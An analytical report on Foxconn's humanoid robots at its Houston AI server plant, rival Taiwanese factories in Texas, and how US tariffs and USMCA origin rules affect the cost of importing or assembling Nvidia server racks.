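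The Houston humanoids might do better or worse than this. But these results came from specialised robots doing a narrow task, with Nvidia's own engineers working on them, so it would be surprising if a general-purpose humanoid were already much more reliable at plugging in cables.

### Humanoids or fixed arms

One of Reuters' sources said the Houston factory suited humanoid robots because it was new and had more space than Foxconn's other AI server sites. Wheeled robots need space to move and turn, and it is easier to plan for that space in a new factory than to clear it on a crowded line.

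Frequent product changes are a better reason. Nvidia argues that a line with fixed settings makes no sense for test trays, because the design changes quickly and the volumes are small. A manufacturer may spend months building a special machine for one tray and then use it for only a year or so. A robot that can learn a new task from examples could, in principle, stay on the line when the product changes. But two adaptable arms bolted to a bench could do the same, so this is an argument for adaptable robots in general, not for humanoids in particular.

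Nvidia (2025) also said in its October announcement that American manufacturers were using robots to overcome labour shortages and bring industry back to the country. That may be true of the sector, but fewer than ten robots can't make much difference to hiring at a plant of this size, particularly while engineers still supervise them.

TBPN Digest's *Nvidia and Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025), a short news summary, objects that specialised arms have historically done narrow, repeatable jobs better than general-purpose machines, and that a fixed workstation with controlled conditions doesn't need a human-shaped robot. It suggests that the choice of humanoids may owe as much to marketing as to engineering. Nvidia supplies software and chips that robot makers use, and a humanoid building Nvidia servers is good advertising for those products.

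The objection has become stronger since 2025 because the newer server trays leave no obvious job for a humanoid. A dexterous robot could plausibly have handled the cables in the GB300 tray, but the Vera Rubin tray has no cables. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said in October 2026 that Foxconn had fully automated the Vera Rubin tray's assembly, according to Newtalk's *Nvidia: Working Closely With Hon Hai, More Than 10 Plants Building Vera Rubin* (2026). Young Liu, Foxconn's chairman, says the company can make one such tray a minute without human intervention, as Taiwan News reported. At that rate, a factory running day and night would make enough trays for 80 racks a day.

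That leaves the jobs around the automated line, such as bringing parts to it, handling unusual orders and working on racks. This work varies more and requires the robot to move about, so mobility is worth paying for. Joseph Tsa, a sales director at the automation company Solomon, estimated that humanoids would need roughly three years to become fully functional in real workplaces. Solomon sells other kinds of automation, but his estimate is consistent with Nvidia's test results.

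Foxconn seems to be hedging on humanoid robots. Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, reports that robots got less attention at the company's technology day in autumn 2026 than the year before, and that Foxconn emphasised industrial and medical models over two-legged humanoids.

### Other American sites and rivals in Texas

Foxconn said in October 2025 that it was also expanding AI server production in Wisconsin and California. It sold its former car plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that year, but planned to stay and make data-centre equipment there with the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its American announcements deserve some caution, because it promised up to 13,000 jobs in Wisconsin in 2017 and cut the commitment to 1,454 in 2021.

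Wistron has been more open about its Texas factory than Foxconn has about Houston. The Fort Worth plant had created more than 500 jobs when it opened in July 2026 and was expected to have created 1,000 by the end of the year, according to Evertiq's *Wistron opens Texas facility to produce Nvidia AI systems* (2026). Wistron aims to make tens of thousands of boards a month there. Since 10,000 boards are enough for about 278 racks, the plant could supply a large rack-assembly business. Press reports put the investment at about $700 million, while Nvidia (2026) gives $800 million.

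Wiwynn, a server maker affiliated with Wistron, opened a factory in September 2026 in Socorro, near El Paso and just across the border from Ciudad Juárez. Yu (2026), in *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub*, reports that the factory is part of a $1.6 billion manufacturing hub and attributes the move to cloud companies wanting production closer to home.

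*Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) reports that eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers have disclosed about $2.9 billion of factory purchases and investment plans in Texas since January 2024, nearly half of their American total. If that sum includes the Wiwynn hub and Wistron's plant in full, only about $600 million is left for the other six companies, including Foxconn, and Foxconn's share of the total is smaller than its publicity suggests. But the sum may count only part of the Wiwynn project, and Foxconn's share could then be larger.

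Foxconn already has more than 40% of the global AI server market, and in autumn 2026 it said it could reach 50% within a few years, with its capacity booked through 2028, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*. If the market doubled in that time, reaching 50% would require Foxconn to make two and a half times as many servers. Houston can supply only a little of that growth at its present size. Harris said more than ten Foxconn plants, totaling millions of square feet, were working on Vera Rubin. Even if Houston is one of them, the building Nvidia described would be at most about an eighth of that space.

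## Tariffs, USMCA rules and how far they explain the move

Most servers from Mexico and Taiwan kept entering the United States duty-free through the tariff disputes of 2025 and 2026, so the tariffs importers paid can't explain much of the move to North America. Fear of future tariffs might explain more, because the US government has repeatedly threatened to tax servers and has offered to spare companies that build in the country.

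### The duty on a server since 2024

Before 2025, servers from Mexico and Taiwan entered the United States duty-free. Servers usually fall under tariff heading 8471, and the United States charges no ordinary duty on them under the Information Technology Agreement, a 1996 trade deal on computer goods. The USMCA therefore gave Mexican servers no tariff advantage over Taiwanese ones, though Mexican servers did have an advantage over Chinese ones, which could owe extra duties.

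In early 2025 President Trump used an emergency-powers law, IEEPA, to impose two tariffs. A 25% tariff on Mexican goods began in March, and within days Trump exempted goods that qualified under the USMCA. A general tariff followed in April, starting at 10% for nearly all countries, including Taiwan. US customs soon excluded smartphones, laptops, hard drives, processors and memory chips from the general tariff, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The exclusion also covered servers, because the official list included all of tariff heading 8471. But it did not apply to the tariff on Mexico, so a server from Guadalajara had to qualify under the USMCA to enter free, while one from Taiwan did not.

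The Supreme Court ended both tariffs on February 20, 2026, when it ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, according to Troutman's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026). The administration then used another law, Section 122, to charge a temporary 10% tariff on imports. Goods that qualified under the USMCA stayed exempt throughout, according to Haynes Boone's *Mexico Remains Shielded from New U.S. Tariffs as Trade Agreement Holds* (2026).

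A month before the ruling, Trump had also put a 25% duty on a narrow set of AI chips under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds. The White House named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. The duty applies to three subheadings for data-processing machines and their parts, and only to chips within set bands of performance and memory speed, as Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains. It has seven exceptions, including one for US data centres. (CCIA, the technology lobby, says that this one covers only sites above 100 megawatts.)

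Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the data-centre exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of computer processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. This may overstate the exemption's effect. Both chips the White House named are less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell, so a GB300 rack may be above the tariff's performance bands and untaxed even without the exemption.

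The duties of July 24, 2026 caused the most confusion about Mexico. USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, imposed 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. It accused them of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Products of Mexico face a 10% duty unless they enter duty-free under the USMCA, according to the official customs guidance, CBP's *Section 301 Forced Labor Import Duties* (2026). Reports that Mexico was exempt and reports that it paid 10% were therefore both partly right. The 10% duty was still in force in November, according to The Rio Times' *US Tariffs on Mexico Stay After Midterms* (2026).

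Taiwan's rate is also 10%, but it includes the ordinary duty, according to EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026). Since the ordinary duty on a server is zero, a Taiwanese server would owe the full 10% unless it is on the list of exempt products. Servers are probably on that list, because the July duties exempt a wide range of goods that earlier tariffs also exempted, according to Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026), and in October CCIA was still describing a tariff on servers as something to prevent.

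| Period | Server from Mexico | Server from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | 0% under the USMCA, otherwise 25% | 0% |
| February to July 2026 | 0% under the USMCA, otherwise up to 10% | probably 0% |
| Since July 24, 2026 | 0% under the USMCA, otherwise up to 10% | probably 0%, at most 10% |

The table leaves out the 25% chip tariff. Since January 2026, that tariff could apply to a server from either country if the server contained a covered chip and had no exemption.

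### The rule of origin for servers

The USMCA has unusually loose origin rules for computers. Under Article 2.10, each member treats listed computer goods as North American when they arrive from another member, regardless of the normal rules of origin. The list covers the machines in tariff heading 8471 and many of their parts. A server rack from Mexico can therefore qualify as North American even if almost all its value comes from Asia.

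CBP's July guidance is consistent with this rule. Its waiver applies to Mexican goods that enter duty-free under the agreement, even if the tariff schedule lists no special USMCA rate for them. Servers have no special rate because their ordinary rate is already zero. But the waiver covers only "products of Mexico", which customs determines separately, based on how much the work done there transformed the parts. If a plant only bolted finished Taiwanese trays into a cabinet, customs might still consider the rack Taiwanese.

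Aaron Lee reports in *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (2026) that in September 2026 Washington was pressing Mexico for a stricter limit on parts from outside North America in AI hardware, particularly Chinese ones. Lee's sources in the server industry said that Mexico had begun consulting Taiwanese manufacturers about ten days earlier, looking for terms both sides could accept. Lee gives no percentage for the limit, but an obvious model is the USMCA's rule for cars, which requires 75% of a car's value to come from North America.

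Mexico argues that the three economies are so intertwined that Mexican factories support American jobs. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government wants the USMCA review to bring more certainty and is negotiating sector by sector, including on electronics, according to the lawyers Rueda, Cordova Solis and colleagues (2026) in *Mexico Retains Preferential Access Under USMCA Despite New U.S. Forced Labor Tariffs*. They consider stricter origin rules a bigger risk to exporters than the 10% rate. This is true for servers, which can qualify very easily under the current rules.

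Sheinbaum and Trump plan to meet at Mar-a-Lago in December 2026. *El reto de México es cerrar un acuerdo arancelario* (Tapia, 2026) reports that Mexico's main aim there is lower tariffs on steel, aluminium and vehicles. A deal could therefore leave the treatment of servers unsettled. Kenneth Smith Ramos, Mexico's former chief USMCA negotiator, told Tapia that Mexico should also seek an exclusion from future Section 232 tariffs. He gave the example of a company that changes its suppliers to meet the origin rules and faces a new tariff two months later. A server maker could be in the same position if it met a new content rule just before Washington widened the chip tariff.

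### What the duties would mean for one rack

This example assumes that a GB300 rack costs $5 million, about the price in the purchase orders described earlier. It also assumes that customs values the rack at that price, that the duty applies to all of it, including the chips, and that no exemption applies. The last column shows how long a delay would cost as much as the duty, at $83,000 for each month a rack sits idle.

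| Duty rate | Duty on the rack | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | none |
| 10% | $500,000 | 6 months |
| 15% | $750,000 | 9 months |
| 25% | $1.25 million | 15 months |

At its 2024 profit margin, Foxconn would earn about $110,000 on such a rack, so Nvidia or the cloud company buying the rack would bear most of any duty.

The rack could not pass a 75% North American content test. The test would allow $1.25 million of parts from outside North America, but the 72 graphics modules alone are worth about $3.4 million. If the modules count as Asian, the rack would reach only 32% even if every other part and all the labour were North American, so it would also fail a 50% test. Using more Mexican fans, cables and steel would make almost no difference, and Mexico could not supply replacements for the chips for many years.

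A flat 75% rule would remove servers from the agreement. Negotiators could instead leave the chips out of the calculation, or require particular parts, such as power supplies and cooling equipment, to come from the region. Mexico could plausibly meet a rule like that.

Losing USMCA treatment might not cost much at first. The importer would owe the 10% July duty on a rack that didn't qualify, or nothing if servers are on that tariff's general exemption list. Losing protection against later tariffs would matter more.

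### The November 2026 proposals

On November 25, 2026, USTR found that manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies burdens US commerce and proposed further Section 301 tariffs. The draft rate for Taiwan is 15%, including the ordinary duty, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). An alternative version would go up to 25%. The proposed tariffs are not in force. Written comments close on January 5, 2027, and hearings begin on January 25.

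Most of what Taiwan's AI industry sells to the United States would be exempt from the draft Section 301 tariffs. *Details of the Section 301 Draft* (Luo, 2026) reports that the draft exempts servers, processing units, circuit assemblies, network switches and chips, but exempts computer power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers only if they are for civil aircraft. A finished rack could therefore enter duty-free with its power and cooling equipment inside, while a factory in Houston that imported the same equipment separately would pay duty on it.

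The extra cost would be small compared with the price of a rack but large compared with the profit from building one. The budget for power, cooling, steel, cabling and assembly is under $400,000 a rack. If all of it went on taxable Taiwanese parts, the duty would be under $60,000 at 15% or $100,000 at 25%, and $60,000 is more than half of the estimated $110,000 profit. The actual duty would be lower, because some of the budget pays for labour in Houston, which isn't subject to import duty.

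A factory can sometimes avoid this problem by operating in a foreign-trade zone, where it can bring in parts duty-free and then pay the rate for the finished product. CBP prevented this for the July duties by requiring importers to fix the duty status of affected parts when the parts enter the zone. If the new tariffs follow the same rule, Foxconn would have to buy the parts in North America, pay the duty or win an exemption. The US government presumably wants companies to buy locally, but until local suppliers have enough capacity, the draft would favour importing finished racks over assembling them in Texas.

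SETN's *Exemption List in the US Section 301 Investigation* names Foxconn's supply chain among those the exemptions would cover. It also reports that Taiwan's cabinet is confident it will keep its existing trade deal with Washington.

USTR proposed no new duties on Mexico. *US Holds Off on Mexico in New Tariff Plan* (Martinez, 2026) reports that USTR included Mexico in the investigation it opened in March, but made no finding on it in November and set no date for one. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, cited good talks with Mexico. The reprieve followed a meeting between Sheinbaum and Trump in China, according to *México libra nueva ola de aranceles de Trump* (El Financiero, 2026). For now, this gives Mexican plants a modest advantage over Houston, because they could import Taiwanese fans and power supplies without paying the proposed US duties, build them into racks and ship the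 racks to the US duty-free under the USMCA.

### The cost of a wider tariff, and the case for one

The larger threat is a second round of chip tariffs. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a POLITICO report, eight unnamed sources said that in August 2026 the administration was considering duties on products that contain chips, including data-centre servers, and that the January exemptions might not carry over. The Commerce Department owed the president a report on data-centre chips by July 1 but had not published one by late August. In October, CCIA said the exemption was still under review.

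CCIA estimates that a 25% duty on chips and servers would cost the United States about $180 billion a year and put 474,000 jobs at risk. It calculates that the duty would act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres and endanger about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031. Its June estimate was $90 billion a year, but the new one uses larger spending plans and a later five-year period. CCIA also argues that tariffs meant to punish overcapacity make no sense for AI hardware, which is in short supply.

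CCIA's members include Amazon and Google, which buy huge numbers of servers and would pay much of the duty. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the $180 billion is the $900 billion spread over five years, and some of that investment might still go ahead late or in a smaller form. Companies could also spend the money on other things in the United States, and a large part of the planned spending would have bought imported hardware anyway. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on lost investment, not as a forecast of how much poorer the country would be.

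The administration argues that foreign overcapacity displaces US production, discourages investment and threatens efforts to bring supply chains and well-paid jobs back, according to USTR's notice opening the overcapacity cases, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026). USTR puts global factory utilisation at about 75%, below a healthy level of roughly 80%, according to PolicyRisk's *US Trade Office Investigates Overproduction by China, EU in Key Sectors*. A factory that can't find buyers at home may sell abroad at prices new American plants can't match. US industry groups supported the proposed tariffs, according to a USTR statement reported in EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026).

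For AI hardware, the security argument is stronger than the overcapacity argument. American data centres depend on chips from a single island, Taiwan, which China claims. Individual buyers have little reason to pay extra to reduce that risk for everyone else, but a tariff can make them pay. The tariff could also cost less than CCIA's estimate if companies can avoid it by investing in US production. According to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad chip tariff is coming but that companies committing to manufacture in the United States would be exempt. He favours limiting each company's duty-free chip imports to an amount tied to the US production it has promised.

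Chip plants take years to build, so in the meantime the tariff would mostly raise prices. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the November tariffs would also make global overcapacity harder to solve.

### Tariffs or customers

The timing suggests that tariffs weren't the main reason for the Guadalajara plant. Foxconn announced it four weeks before Trump won the 2024 election, and had planned its Houston server rooms even earlier. Trump was already campaigning on higher tariffs, so Foxconn may have been hedging, but it wasn't responding to any of the measures that followed.

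Trade policy still played a part, because US duties on Chinese goods gave customers such as Dell and HPE a reason to move orders out of China. The duties explain why these customers preferred Mexico to China, but they explain much less about why they would prefer Mexico to Taiwan, since servers from both places faced zero duty.

Tariffs are more likely to have influenced the Houston plant. Nvidia announced it in April 2025, days after customs had excluded electronics from the new tariffs and while Lutnick was saying that the exclusion was temporary. The threat of a tariff can change a decision even if nobody ever pays it. If Foxconn's customers saw a one-in-five chance of a 25% duty on finished racks, the expected cost would be $250,000 a rack, which is large compared with any saving from assembling it in Asia.

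But assembling racks in Houston saves on tariffs only if finished racks are taxed more heavily than their parts. If the US taxed the chips too, the Houston plant would have to import them and pay the tariff. The plant would then save on tariffs only if it earned Nvidia or its customers an exemption, and it isn't clear that assembling servers would count towards Lutnick's quota. The plant could still earn political goodwill, which is valuable to companies that keep asking for exemptions.

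Executives have said little that shows how far tariffs and USMCA rules explain the move. When Nvidia announced the Texas plants, Jensen Huang said that American manufacturing would help it meet demand and make its supply chain more resilient, but he had good reason not to describe the investment as a response to pressure.

Judging by the trade figures, demand seems to have mattered more than tariffs. Taiwan was still the largest supplier of servers to the United States in early 2026, slightly ahead of Mexico, though its sales should have fallen if tariffs had pushed assembly out of Taiwan. Foxconn also says its capacity is booked through 2028. A company that needs new factories anyway can put some near its customers without closing any in Asia.

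Faster delivery also favours North America, though a month at sea costs a buyer only about $83,000 a rack. That is enough to influence where Foxconn puts a new plant when the duty is zero everywhere. A 10% duty on racks from only one country would cost six times as much and outweigh the shipping advantage.
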